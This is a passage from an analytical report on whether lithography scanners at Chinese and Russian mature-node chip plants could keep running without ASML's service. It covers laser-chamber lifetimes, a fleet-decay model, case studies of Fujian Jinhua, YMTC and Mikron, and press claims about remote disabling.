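A scanner that has run for twenty years may depend on circuit boards and workstations that nobody makes any more. Plants can buy some of these second-hand, and a competent electronics shop can repair many boards. Software is harder to maintain without the maker. The plant gets no corrections for faults, may be unable to install a replacement module that needs a newer software version, and could lose any function that depends on an expiring key. None of this wears out at a predictable rate, and makers publish no lifetimes for it.

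The table lists the failure modes. Its last column is a judgement based on the nature of each job, because makers do not publish which jobs customers can do alone.

| Part | How it fails | Published life or interval | Main makers | Could plant staff replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser chamber | Electrodes wear with each pulse | 40 to 70 billion pulses, about 10 to 17 months of heavy use | Cymer, Gigaphoton | Yes, with training and stock; rebuilding is much harder |
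| Line-narrowing module | Optics deteriorate under the light | 60 to 110 billion pulses, about 15 to 27 months | Cymer, Gigaphoton | Yes, with training and stock |
| i-line lamp | Burns out | Routine consumable | Lamp manufacturers | Yes |
| Pumps, valves, simple sensors | At random | None | Industrial suppliers | Often |
| Stage and its measuring system | At random | None | Scanner makers and their suppliers | Doubtful without calibration tools |
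| Projection lens | Slow drift and dimming | None, probably decades with service | Zeiss for ASML | No, though staff might adjust it |
| Computers and software | Boards fail, keys expire, versions clash | None | Scanner makers, electronics firms | Boards often, software rarely |

### An old dry scanner beside an immersion machine

An old dry scanner has several advantages that should help it outlast an immersion one, though they don't guarantee that it will. It has no water system, which on an immersion machine can leave bubbles or droplets on the wafer. The immersion hood, which holds the water in place, affects how many defects end up on the chips, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists improvements to it among the machine's selling points. A dry scanner's stage is also slower, and the chips it makes tolerate more drift.

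The laser is the exception. Gigaphoton's *4-kHz ArF Excimer Laser for 80-nm Technology Node* describes a laser of the kind used in older dry scanners. It fires 4,000 pulses a second, compared with 6,000 in the NXT:1980Di. If both fire for the same share of the time, the older laser uses about 32 billion pulses a year instead of 48 billion. But chambers of that period had shorter lives. One Gigaphoton laser for the 65 nanometre generation ran for a little over 15 billion pulses between chamber services, or about six months at this rate. The older laser's pulses also carry only 5 millijoules each, a third of what some later models deliver, so it may need more of them to expose the same wafer. Unless its owner has fitted newer chambers, the old dry scanner can need chamber services more often than the newer machine.

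Mature lines can also run their scanners hard. ASML (2008) announced that 76 of its machines, including i-line, 248 nanometre and argon fluoride models, had each processed more than a million wafers in twelve months, an average of more than 114 an hour, day and night. The American Enterprise Institute report by Fedasiuk and Torres puts the theoretical ceiling for an NXT:1980-class machine at 2.4 million passes a year. The older machines were doing over 40% of that well before many of the advanced Chinese lines existed.

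Older machines fall into two groups by light source. An i-line scanner has a cheap, familiar lamp and the loosest tolerances. A 248 or dry 193 nanometre scanner also has loose tolerances, but it needs a regular supply of laser parts from one of two companies.

### The claim of a visit every six months

Fedasiuk and Torres write that DUV immersion machines need specialised maintenance approximately every six months, which ASML often provides on site. They add that the existing fleet could run indefinitely if service continues. Their footnote for the six-month figure cites only *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

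CNAS attributes the figure to one semiconductor manufacturing expert, whom it does not name, so the figure cannot be traced further. It also says ASML's tools need maintenance that only ASML can provide, which Fedasiuk and Torres soften to "often". TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, presented the figure as a finding of the CNAS report without mentioning that it came from one expert. All three accounts rely on that expert for the figure, so they are not independent sources.

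The six-month figure is still believable. It is close to Cymer's old interval of seven to eight months for immersion lasers, and closer to the half-year that chambers in older lasers could last. Other parts of the scanner have their own maintenance schedules, which might well include a visit every six months. For an immersion machine with the 2017 laser upgrade, though, six months is about four months shorter than the published laser interval.

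The maker replaces parts at set intervals so that they don't fail during production, but the customer can postpone the work and accept the risk. Neefs and colleagues note that makers typically have no authority over the maintenance strategy and depend on customers' willingness to replace parts early. After one missed visit, a plant would probably see more rejected wafers, more unplanned stops and some loss of overlay accuracy. After several, it would need new laser parts or would have to take the machine out of use.

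CNAS also predicts that a service cut-off would "significantly degrade" China's immersion fleet in a year. It gives no calculation, but the laser data allow a rough check. If every chamber is good for 60 billion pulses and fires 48 billion a year, it lasts 15 months. If the chambers' ages are also evenly spread when service stops, 80% of the machines (12 in every 15) would have passed their chamber's rated life after a year without replacements. The prediction is therefore reasonable for heavily used immersion scanners whose owners have no spare chambers and no other supplier. A plant with one new chamber per machine gains another 15 months. Running the machines at half the pace doubles the life of both the original and the spare chambers, because wear depends on the number of pulses.

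The check provides no evidence that the one-year figure applies to i-line machines. CNAS made its prediction about immersion scanners and does not extend it to older machines.

### The argument that a ban would hand over the machines

CNAS expects a scanner fleet to decay rapidly without its maker. In a November 2026 analysis on the website LithoWar, @lithos_graphein instead expects a Chinese company to take over the servicing and learn from it how to build scanners.

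The author names no employer, so outsiders cannot confirm the claimed experience. The piece seems to be by someone who knows chip plants, but it is also advocacy, and the author promises a sequel on better ways to limit Chinese production. The factual claims are worth following up, and the conclusions have to be judged on their reasoning.

That reasoning has four steps. ASML abandons about 350 immersion scanners, worth over $25 billion. A local toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, is then free to service them and take them apart. That work gives it access to the machine data that the plants cannot see. It can then use the data to follow ASML's process for improving its designs, and so build the scanners that China cannot now buy.

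The first step holds up. It implies about $71 million a machine, which fits other estimates of what China paid.

The second is partly right. Chinese plants already have the machines, and a service contract does not physically stop anyone from opening one. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes plants improving their immersion scanners with grey-market parts and reverse engineering while ASML still provides basic maintenance. TrendForce relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that China damaged an older ASML system while taking it apart. If true, it shows that someone tried before any general ban, and that people learn less from dismantling a scanner than they might hope. A ban would remove one deterrent, since plants would no longer have service to lose by opening their machines. It would also make every running machine harder to replace,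 so reverse engineers would probably get the broken ones.

The third step is the weakest. If the plants cannot read the data now, ASML's departure would not make it readable. Someone would still have to break the protection or attach their own sensors, and a determined plant could attempt either today. A ban would give Chinese engineers a stronger reason to work on the problem full time, and ASML would have no staff on site to notice.

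On the fourth step, the data would help a company diagnose and calibrate scanners, which is what a cut-off plant needs, but it would be much less help in making a Zeiss lens. The author's argument about Nikon is more persuasive and does not depend on secret data. If advanced plants turn down Nikon's scanners because they have built their processes around ASML, then ASML's presence also keeps Chinese rivals out, and a ban would give those rivals captive customers.

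Dry scanners contain older technology than immersion scanners, so ASML and its home governments have less to lose if somebody copies it. They are also easier to keep in usable, if degraded, condition. A local service company would most likely succeed first with dry scanners, which makes withholding service less effective against mature plants whether or not the author is right about immersion.

### A model of fleet decay

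The simple calculation below shows how much a fleet's running time depends on spare parts and on whether plants share them. The inputs are illustrative because the real failure rates are secret.

Suppose 100 identical scanners lose their service on the same day. Each has five vital modules, all of different kinds, and stops if any of them fails. Each module fails at random, once in ten years on average. The owners hold 20 spares of each kind and can fit them immediately, but cannot repair a failed module or buy another. This resembles the model of Neefs and colleagues without the maker. In their model, the maker reorders parts when stock runs low, repairs many of the failed ones, and makes emergency repairs when stock runs out.

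While all 100 machines run, each kind of module fails ten times a year. The spares therefore last

20 / (100 × 0.1) = 2 years

and until then the ban has no visible effect on output. After that, what matters is what the owners do with a stopped machine. If they leave it alone, any of five modules can take out a scanner for good, so the fleet shrinks at a rate of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year. Three years after the spares run out, the number still running is

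100 × e^(−0.5 × 3) = 100 × e^(−1.5) ≈ 22

But a scanner that stops because of one module still contains four good ones. With cannibalisation, those four become spares for other machines. If the owners share parts perfectly, the fleet shrinks only as fast as the stock of any one kind of module, at 0.1 a year:

100 × e^(−0.1 × 3) = 100 × e^(−0.3) ≈ 74

Without cannibalisation, the fleet falls to 60 machines about 3.0 years after the day of the ban. With perfect sharing, this takes about 7.1 years. If the scanners were the bottleneck, as Neefs and colleagues say they are in modern plants, output is then down by about 40%.

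Small changes in the inputs move these dates a long way.

| Assumption changed | Spares last (years) | 60 machines left, no cannibalisation (years) | 60 machines left, perfect sharing (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Failure rate 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Failure rate 0.05, or local repair of half the failed modules | 4.0 | 6.0 | 14.2 |
| No spares | 0 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Wear-out: the rate starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.02 each year | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
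| Drift: a tenth of running machines lose calibration each year, with no cure | 2.2 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Local repair helps as much as a lower failure rate, which is why the skills of a plant's own engineers matter so much. Wear-out hurts most in the long run, because parts taken from an idle machine are as old as the ones they replace. Drift disables a machine but leaves its modules usable, so the machine can supply parts to others. Spare modules cannot restore a machine that has drifted. On lines with loose tolerances, drift might not take a machine out of service.

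Even on the basic assumptions, 74 machines is an upper limit, because failures do not arrive evenly and the scarcest of the five kinds of part sets the number of complete scanners. Allowing for chance lowers the figure to roughly 68. If ten plants own ten machines each, with two spares of every kind, and none will share parts, the total drops to the mid-fifties, because plants with few failures do not supply those with many. A government could order its companies to pool parts, and state ownership makes that easier, but competing chipmakers have good reasons to hide what they hold.

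Some stockpiled parts may also not work. The University of Twente's *ASML increasing predictability* describes a recurring problem with spare parts that arrive broken. ASML replaces them, but a cut-off plant cannot count on that. If two of the 20 spares did not work, the other 18 would last 1.8 years.

The model's largest gap is the laser. A failure rate of 0.1 may be reasonable for a stage or a pump, but a laser chamber rated for 60 billion pulses, in a scanner that fires 48 billion a year, needs replacing 0.8 times a year, eight times as often. Twenty spare chambers would cover 100 busy immersion scanners for three months. The chambers already fitted have half their life left on average, which brings the total to about ten months of full production before the rated pulses run out. Sharing chambers between scanners cannot help much, because moving a chamber does not add to the pulses it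 has left.

To reach the 7.1 years of the optimistic case, the owners would need around 430 new chambers for their 100 scanners, or another company to supply or rebuild them. They could also run chambers past their rated life, and Cymer's field results suggest some would last. But a government judging how long a ban would take to work on a fleet of 193 nanometre machines should first ask how many laser chambers the plants have stored. The same applies to 248 nanometre lines, though chamber lives and usage there may differ. I-line machines have no laser chambers, so how long they run depends on the slower decay of stages, electronics and sensors.

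## Case evidence: chip plants that lost vendor support

The fleet model above uses illustrative failure rates, and plants that lost vendor support offer a rough check on it. Three cases are documented well enough to discuss: Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory start-up that American suppliers left in 2018; Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large Chinese memory maker that lost American engineers in 2022; and the Russian chipmakers Mikron and Angstrem, which came under Western sanctions the same year.

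In each case a government forced the change on the plant, so comparing output before and after should help show how much vendor support mattered. The comparison can't isolate the effect of losing lithography service, because the same decisions also cut off new machines, materials and sometimes partners.

### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Jinhua belonged to the provincial government of Fujian, in southeastern China, and was building a plant for DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Clarke reports in *US ban set to thwart Chinese DRAM entry* that the company planned to make 60,000 wafers a month on a 32 nanometre process, at an eventual cost of $5.3 billion. Although this is nominally a mature node, 32 nanometres is below the limit of a single immersion exposure, so the finest layers would still have needed immersion scanners and repeated patterning.

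The plant was far from that size when the United States acted. Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), a Bloomberg story, put the plant's staff at about 1,000 and its pilot line's output at 5,000 usable wafers a month, or 8% of the plan. The South China Morning Post reported that trial production had begun only that year. Engineers from ASML and KLA, an American maker of inspection tools, were at the plant training Jinhua's staff to use the machines.

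The US Commerce Department announced on 29 October 2018 that it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List, effective the next day. *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018) described the plant as close to completing substantial production capacity, probably with American technology. Applied Materials, which makes deposition equipment among other tools, pulled its staff out on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. KLA and Lam Research, which makes etching machines, also recalled their staff. Bloomberg's story suggests that ASML drew back too.

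Jinhua had some reason to expect trouble. It was already fighting the American memory maker Micron in court, and earlier that year an American ban had crippled the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for three months. But Applied was still shipping components to the plant on 20 September, less than six weeks before the ban on Jinhua, and a plant still waiting for its first full set of machines has little chance to build up spares.

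The listing affected more than access to engineers. AnandTech's *U.S. Government Indicts Chinese DRAM Maker JHICC on Industrial Espionage* expected it to block even Windows 7 licences for the computers in production tools. UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker developing the manufacturing process with Jinhua, suspended its work within days.

Production seems to have stopped soon afterwards. According to press reports in January 2019, the plant would halt production that March, about five months after the ban. There are no reliable public figures for its output since then. The court record doesn't provide them either, because the American criminal case, which ended in Jinhua's acquittal in February 2024, was about whether the company had stolen Micron's trade secrets.

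A plant at this stage depends on its vendors' engineers to install each machine, connect it to gas, power and water, calibrate it and prove that it meets its specification. Then the plant has to adjust hundreds of process steps until enough chips on each wafer work. If one type of machine is missing, no wafer can be finished. Jinhua bought its equipment mainly from Applied, Lam and KLA, according to DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*. Losing those vendors would have stopped the plant even if its scanners had worked.

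CXMT, another Chinese company trying to enter the DRAM business at the time, gives some idea of what Jinhua might have become. Washington did not list CXMT in 2018. The company is now fourth in the world by DRAM shipments and had revenue of 50.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The comparison is loose because CXMT had its own source of technology, while Jinhua lost UMC. It supports the view that a complete cut-off can end a start-up. It provides very little evidence about established lines, but it is relevant to the mature-node plants that China has yet to finish building.

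### YMTC, 2022

YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. When YMTC lost vendor support, it was a far stronger company than Jinhua had been. In 2022 it released a chip with 232 layers of memory cells, matching the world's best. It had one plant running and a second under construction, and had been stockpiling foreign equipment in case of American restrictions, according to Blocks and Files.

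Within a week of the export rules of 7 October 2022, the American suppliers Applied, KLA and Lam had begun to pull employees out of YMTC or were preparing to, Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported, citing unnamed sources. Some American citizens who worked for Chinese chipmakers, including YMTC, reportedly resigned.

Accounts differ on how far the vendors withdrew. Evertiq, an electronics news site, wrote that the three companies had stopped all service and support in China. S&P Global described a narrower withdrawal, in which KLA stopped servicing Chinese lines that made advanced chips and Lam told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers until further notice. The narrower account fits the rule better, since the rule applied to US persons and to advanced production. ASML also held back only its American staff, so its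 Dutch and Chinese engineers could keep working.

At the end of 2022 the United States added YMTC to the Entity List, which made American parts and machines much harder to get.

Many people expected production to suffer. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* predicted that if YMTC's own employees could not install new tools and repair old ones, the company would eventually have to reduce its output or stop making 3D NAND. The article's assumption that ASML's engineers could not help at all was too sweeping. It also noted that nobody outside the company knew whether YMTC's engineers were qualified to do the repairs.

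More than three years later, YMTC's plants were running near full capacity. *长存控股第一季度净利润超300亿元，研发费用率低于行业均值* (郑, 2026) gives the main figures from the prospectus that YMTC's parent company filed in August 2026 for a stock market listing. Capacity utilisation, the share of possible output actually produced, was 94.42% in 2023, 97.91% in 2025 and 98.02% in the first quarter of 2026. Annual revenue rose from 18.74 billion yuan in 2023 to 63.18 billion in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, YMTC had 14% of world NAND shipments, according to the research firm Counterpoint, and ranked among the top three for the first time.

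A company selling shares wants to look healthy, but Counterpoint's shipment estimate points the same way as the prospectus.

Most of YMTC's recent revenue growth came from higher memory prices. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 47.04 billion yuan, almost three times the average quarter of 2025. The average price of its NAND products was 172.72% above the 2025 level, according to 财经杂志's *长存控股闯关IPO*. Dividing the revenue ratio by the price ratio (2.98 / 2.73) gives a rise of only about 9% in the amount of memory sold, though some observers had expected the plant to shrink.

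Utilisation has a different weakness as evidence, because it doesn't fall if a machine breaks for good and the company stops counting it as capacity. YMTC also spent about 96.4 billion yuan on plant, equipment and other long-term assets between January 2023 and March 2026. New lines could have made up for losses on old ones, and company-wide totals wouldn't show this. The figures therefore show that YMTC as a whole coped, but not how its 2022 machines have aged.

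### How YMTC kept going

YMTC never lost all outside help. SemiAnalysis described a gap in the rules that let a Chinese plant buy an etching chamber from Lam's factory in Malaysia even though Lam could not ship the same chamber from the United States. The sale was legal, even to customers on the Entity List, as long as no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing the chamber. The December 2024 rule targeted this kind of route. Toolmakers from other countries also kept selling to restricted Chinese companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that these sales were only slightly lower in early 2025 than in 2024.

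Chinese suppliers made up for some of the lost support. The South China Morning Post, citing two unnamed people, reported that after Lam suspended supplies and service, YMTC worked with domestic toolmakers to copy important parts of the Lam machines it already owned. By September 2024, Chinese companies such as AMEC, Naura and Piotech were handling more of YMTC's main production steps, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024), though YMTC still relied on essential tools from ASML and Lam.

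The shift has continued. In November, Wang's *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (2026) reported that YMTC wants up to 70% of the equipment in its fourth plant to come from Chinese makers, a much larger share than in its existing plants. In August, 17 semiconductor companies signed projects worth more than 6 billion yuan in the district of Wuhan where YMTC has its plants, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026). The companies include makers of components, which a plant needs most when its vendors leave.

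虎嗅网 argues that the controls interrupted YMTC's technical progress, its expansion and its move into expensive products. Its best chip in mass production had 267 layers in 2026, only 35 more than in 2022. However, *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC's output now has a more advanced mix of layer counts than that of South Korea's SK Hynix. YMTC still lists access to key machines and spare parts among the risks in its prospectus, and *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) notes that its advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment.

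Most of this concerns etching and deposition, where Chinese companies are far stronger than in lithography. A company that can copy a worn part of an etching chamber may not know how to calibrate a scanner's stage. There is no public evidence that ASML ever stopped servicing YMTC's scanners. If it had, it would be remarkable for a plant to be running at 98% of capacity three and a half years later.

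3D NAND also requires only modest lithography. Manufacturers add storage capacity mostly by stacking more layers, which depends on deposition and deep etching. Scanners using 248 nanometre light can print some of the coarser patterns. In that respect, YMTC's plants are more like a mature line than like one making 7 nanometre processors.

### Service cuts at other Chinese plants

The December 2024 rule led to further withdrawals. By March 2025 Applied Materials had been forced to stop maintaining equipment for some customers in China, according to TrendForce's *ASML Moves Ahead with New Beijing Repair Hub in 2025* (2025), which drew on the South China Morning Post. The report does not name the customers, so nobody can match the loss of service to a change in output. The same month, ASML was planning to open a "reuse and repair" centre in Beijing.

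SMIC and the plants linked to Huawei add little to the case evidence. They have faced years of restrictions on what they can buy, but there is no evidence that a lithography maker stopped servicing any of their running plants. SMIC's continued production at 7 nanometres therefore does not show that a plant can keep running without ASML's service.

### Mikron and Angstrem after 2022

The Russian plants are the closest match to older lines on older scanners. Mikron and Angstrem, in Zelenograd, near Moscow, make chips at 250 to 90 nanometres and use ASML's PAS 5500 machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool*. ASML shipped the first PAS 5500 in May 1991, and Hofman calls it ASML's longest-lived lithography platform in the company history *Three decades of PAS 5500* (2021). The family includes i-line machines and dry DUV machines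 of both wavelengths, but no immersion scanners.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European sanctions barred the sale of lithography machines and their spare parts to Russia. ASML told Reuters that it sells no products or services in Russia, has sent nothing there in recent years and had sold few tools there even before the sanctions. Militarnyi's *Russia obtained Dutch equipment to produce chips for its weapons* quotes the statement.

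The statement makes the case harder to interpret. If ASML did little business in Russia before 2022, the plants may already have been repairing most of their own machines and buying parts from traders. In that case, the sanctions took away less than a servicing ban would take from a Chinese plant with ASML engineers on site. The Russian plants had also had years to adapt, since Western governments began sanctioning Russian technology in 2014.

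Evidence that the machines still run is indirect. According to Russian customs data obtained by the Dutch newspaper Trouw, small importers bought parts for old ASML machines through Chinese intermediaries at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023 (The Moscow Times, *Russian Firms Bought Dutch Microchip-Making Machine Parts via China*, 2024). Reuters reported that the purchases went through secondary markets (*Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw*, 2024).

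The Dutch trade journalist van Gerven (2024), in *Evidence of rudimentary Russian chip manufacturing operations surfaces*, concluded that Russia probably had at least one active production line, but that there was little direct evidence. This seems right, since traders would be unlikely to import parts for two years if no one were using the machines. But a purchase could be a cheap sensor or a complete module, and the number of purchases doesn't show how many wafers a plant finished.

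There seem to be no public figures for wafer output or yield at Mikron or Angstrem since 2022. The news about Mikron's finances is bad, but it is hard to connect to the company's scanners. In October 2026 CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026) reported that Mikron had pledged property and equipment against loans of 11.6 billion roubles, most of which went on refinancing older debt. Its parent, Element, borrowed 8.6 billion roubles from state-controlled Sberbank amid losses and falling revenue, according to CNews' *Главный микроэлектронный холдинг России занял 8,6 млрд у структуры Сбербанка* (2026). Sources told CNews that Element was short of money for a new power electronics plant. Broken scanners could reduce a chipmaker's revenue, but so could weak demand, and Element's revenue also comes from other businesses.

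Another Zelenograd chipmaker, NM-Tech, aims to bring its Fab-200 plant to full capacity in 2028, according to CNews' *Таинственный российский производитель чипов выведет крупный завод по производству чипов* (2026). The plant uses 200-millimetre wafers, which are common on older lines. Expanding production there six years into the sanctions would be strong evidence that such lines can keep running without vendor support. Full capacity is still only a target, and progress is hard to check because the company has tried to keep all its projects secret since 2022, according to CNews' *Таинственный производитель чипов запустит корпусирование микросхем под Москвой* (2026).

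Russia has also begun to build its own scanners. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center and Planar, a Belarusian company, have produced a machine for 350 nanometre chips, according to heise online's *Chip production*. Tom's Hardware notes that neither Mikron nor Angstrem makes chips that coarse, so the machine could take over only undemanding layers while the PAS 5500s print the rest. A 130 nanometre machine that was due in 2026 would be far more useful, because it could replace some of the ASML machines at their main work.

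The Russian plants' need for spare parts depends heavily on how hard they run their scanners. An older laser's chamber that needs service after six months at full pace would last more than two years at a fifth of that pace. Mikron's products include chips for public transport passes, according to Kyiv Post. If Mikron and Angstrem make modest numbers of simple chips, they could keep their machines running with far fewer parts than a busy commercial plant would need.

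### What separates the cases

The table compares the cases on the points most likely to affect how a plant copes.

| | Fujian Jinhua | YMTC | Mikron and Angstrem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of withdrawal | 29 October 2018 | October 2022 | Early 2022 |
| Plant beforehand | New, with a pilot line at 8% of planned output | Running, with a second plant under construction | Running, on scanners of a 1991 design |
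| What it lost | Engineers, parts and new tools from Applied, Lam and KLA, apparently ASML's help, and UMC's process work | American engineers, then most American parts and tools | Legal access to Western machines and parts; ASML's earlier support was probably slight |
| Warning time | One day for the ban itself, after months of legal trouble | Long enough to stockpile equipment | Sanctions since 2014; size of stocks unknown |
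| Other suppliers | Few in 2018 | Chinese toolmakers, other foreign makers, some foreign-made American tools | Traders in old parts; a first Russian-Belarusian scanner |
| Output afterwards | Apparently stopped in 2019 | Grew, with 98% utilisation in early 2026 | Probably continued, at an unknown level |
| Quality of the record | Press reports, many from unnamed sources | Good for output, poor for individual machines | Customs data and company statements, with no production figures |

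A new plant can survive the loss of vendor support. YMTC was building its second plant when the American engineers left, and it has since started up new lines without them and is now equipping a fourth plant. Jinhua, by contrast, lacked experienced staff and a finished process of its own. A new plant belonging to an established chipmaker should therefore cope much better than one belonging to a new company.

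The extent of the withdrawal probably matters more. YMTC could still turn to foreign makers and didn't have to replace every vendor at once. Jinhua lost its main suppliers and its technology partner within days. The Russian plants lost legal access to nearly all Western suppliers, but they needed parts for machines so old that traders already had many of them.

Warning time plausibly helps a chip plant, but this is unproven. YMTC stockpiled before the rules took effect and then did well, but nobody has published how large the stockpile was or how long it lasted. A company with YMTC's money and state support might have done almost as well by finding new suppliers afterwards. The three cases differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

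The evidence on lithography is even thinner, because ASML probably stayed in the case with the best output figures. There are no output figures for Russia, where ASML is absent. Jinhua may have lost ASML's help, but so much else went wrong there that its scanners could hardly have made a difference. None of the three cases can confirm or refute CNAS's prediction that a servicing ban would badly degrade an immersion fleet in a year.

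The cases also illustrate how cutting off vendor support weakens oversight. Before the ban, ASML and KLA engineers were on Jinhua's plant floor and could see what it was doing. Outsiders now rely on customs records to judge whether Russian production lines are active, and one Russian chipmaker hides its projects altogether.

A mature Hua Hong plant would enter a servicing ban in much the same position as YMTC. Hua Hong is experienced and has running lines, it has had months of public debate in which to stockpile, and it can buy Chinese tools for many steps other than lithography. But under the April text of the MATCH Act it would also lose the help of ASML, Nikon and Canon, and YMTC's record gives little reason for confidence that it could cope without them. The Russian plants suggest that some production on dry scanners could continue for years, but they don't show that a busy commercial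 line could keep up its usual volume.

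## Press reports and technical evidence on remote disabling

Withholding service takes months or years to stop a scanner. Disabling it remotely could take minutes, and the plant's stock of spare parts would make no difference. Since 2024, many news articles have said that ASML can disable its machines remotely, but nearly all of them repeat one story about EUV machines, which are not needed to make chips at mature nodes.

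### The Bloomberg story of May 2024

Bloomberg Law published *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* on 21 May 2024, the day after Taiwan inaugurated a new president. The article cites people familiar with the matter for its claim that both companies have ways to disable the most sophisticated chipmaking machines if China invades.

TechCentral reprinted the full text. Two anonymous people said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said that when the Dutch government met ASML about the threat, the company reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. They added that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risks. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and three American government bodies did not reply.

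The sources were vague about the method. They said that EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and that ASML could force a shut-off as part of that, which could mean a direct command, a software update or something else. Bloomberg did not report whether anyone had tested the shut-off or whether the machine's owner could reverse it. It said the shut-off applied to EUV machines but did not say the same of DUV machines.

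Other outlets soon changed the details. heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* and Wccftech's *U.S. Assured Of Remote Kill Switch For Advanced Chip Making Machines* both say ASML gave the assurance to the US government. Bloomberg wrote only "officials", but it tied the assurance to a meeting with the Dutch government, so the officials were most likely Dutch. DatacenterDynamics wrote that ASML had reportedly installed a kill switch in a machine and that ASML had run the invasion simulations, neither of which Bloomberg reported.

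The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) and TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) describe a shutdown delivered through a software update during maintenance, which is a reasonable reading of Bloomberg's report but more specific than its wording. TNW also quoted ASML's website, which says embedded software "steers and controls" all of its lithography systems, and guessed that a kill switch might be somewhere in the millions of lines of code. None of these five outlets cited its own source for the switch, so their articles don't corroborate Bloomberg's.

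The story is also about TSMC, which would want its machines to stop if China invaded. It could keep a connection open for ASML, let ASML's engineers in or shut the machines down itself. A Chinese plant facing a foreign cut-off would try to keep ASML out. Even if the story is entirely accurate, it doesn't show that ASML could stop a scanner against the will of the company running it.

TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable". According to The Register, he said this was because the plants depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States. A plant could therefore fail because it lost outside support, even if nobody disabled its machines remotely.

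### What ASML and officials have said since

Two days after the story, a Taiwanese lawmaker asked the new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it. Wu replied that "it can be done" and that any machine linked online can be controlled remotely, including stopping it, according to Bloomberg News' *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). On its face, this also applies to DUV scanners if they are connected. But Wu was speaking about networked machinery in general, and he did not say that ASML had built a stop command into its products.

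ASML has been more open about monitoring its machines than about stopping them. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that an EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied. Gerstl's *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China* describes documents that ASML reportedly used in Washington to support its denial. According to these documents, 314 EUV machines are in operation worldwide and 26 have been decommissioned, none of them in China, and ASML can automatically detect interruptions, unusual behaviour and lost connections across the fleet. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has since repeated that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

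ASML says that its EUV machines send it data, but that doesn't prove that it can send a stop command back. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company's defence that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes, exist in small numbers and need constant servicing, so nobody could move or run one without ASML knowing. Press accounts don't mention the stronger argument that a stolen machine would not start without ASML's permission. This omission is only weak evidence that EUV machines can run without a regular signal from the maker, because ASML may have wanted to keep such a feature secret.

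Dutch ministers have neither confirmed nor denied Bloomberg's 2024 story in their written answers to parliament on related subjects. In October 2024, two ministers answered questions about old ASML machines in Russia (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga*, 2024). They said the machines might be making chips that contribute to the Russian war industry, and refused to say how many there were because a company's past exports are confidential. In July 2026, the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, answered questions about the EUV accusation and wrote that the government does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). Under that policy, a minister probably couldn't confirm the meeting Bloomberg reported, but neither set of questions asked about remote disabling.

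The machines in Russia are the closest thing to a test of remote disabling on older lines. They apparently kept running after February 2022, although the Dutch government would have welcomed a shutdown. This doesn't show that ASML tried to disable them and failed. The machines are old, and traders may have moved some of them between owners, so many may never have had a connection to ASML.

### Four ways to stop a scanner

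The phrase "kill switch" covers several mechanisms that need different kinds of access. A plant can block some of them, but not others, by unplugging a cable.

The maker could stop a machine by sending it a live command over a network. This requires a working connection at that moment and software in the machine that accepts the command. Chip plants control what enters their networks because their process settings are among their most valuable secrets. A link for remote diagnosis can also be built to carry data outward only.

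A remote stop command cannot reach a plant that is disconnected from outside networks. Chinese plants have already had time to disconnect their machines, and an invasion of Taiwan could cut the network cables before anyone sent the command. Makers offer remote diagnosis for DUV scanners, so some machines at mature plants may well have an outside connection, but there is no public evidence that these scanners accept a stop command.

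The maker could add code to a software update that stops the machine on a certain date or under certain conditions. The maker would need access only once, over a network or through an engineer who installs the update on site. A plant that later isolates itself would still be vulnerable to any such code it had already installed.

Mature plants should be less exposed than advanced ones to remote disabling through software updates, because they avoid changing a process that works and their old scanners receive few updates. ASML's description of its embedded software covers all its lithography systems, so the company could presumably write code to disable a DUV scanner remotely, but nobody has publicly shown that it has done so.

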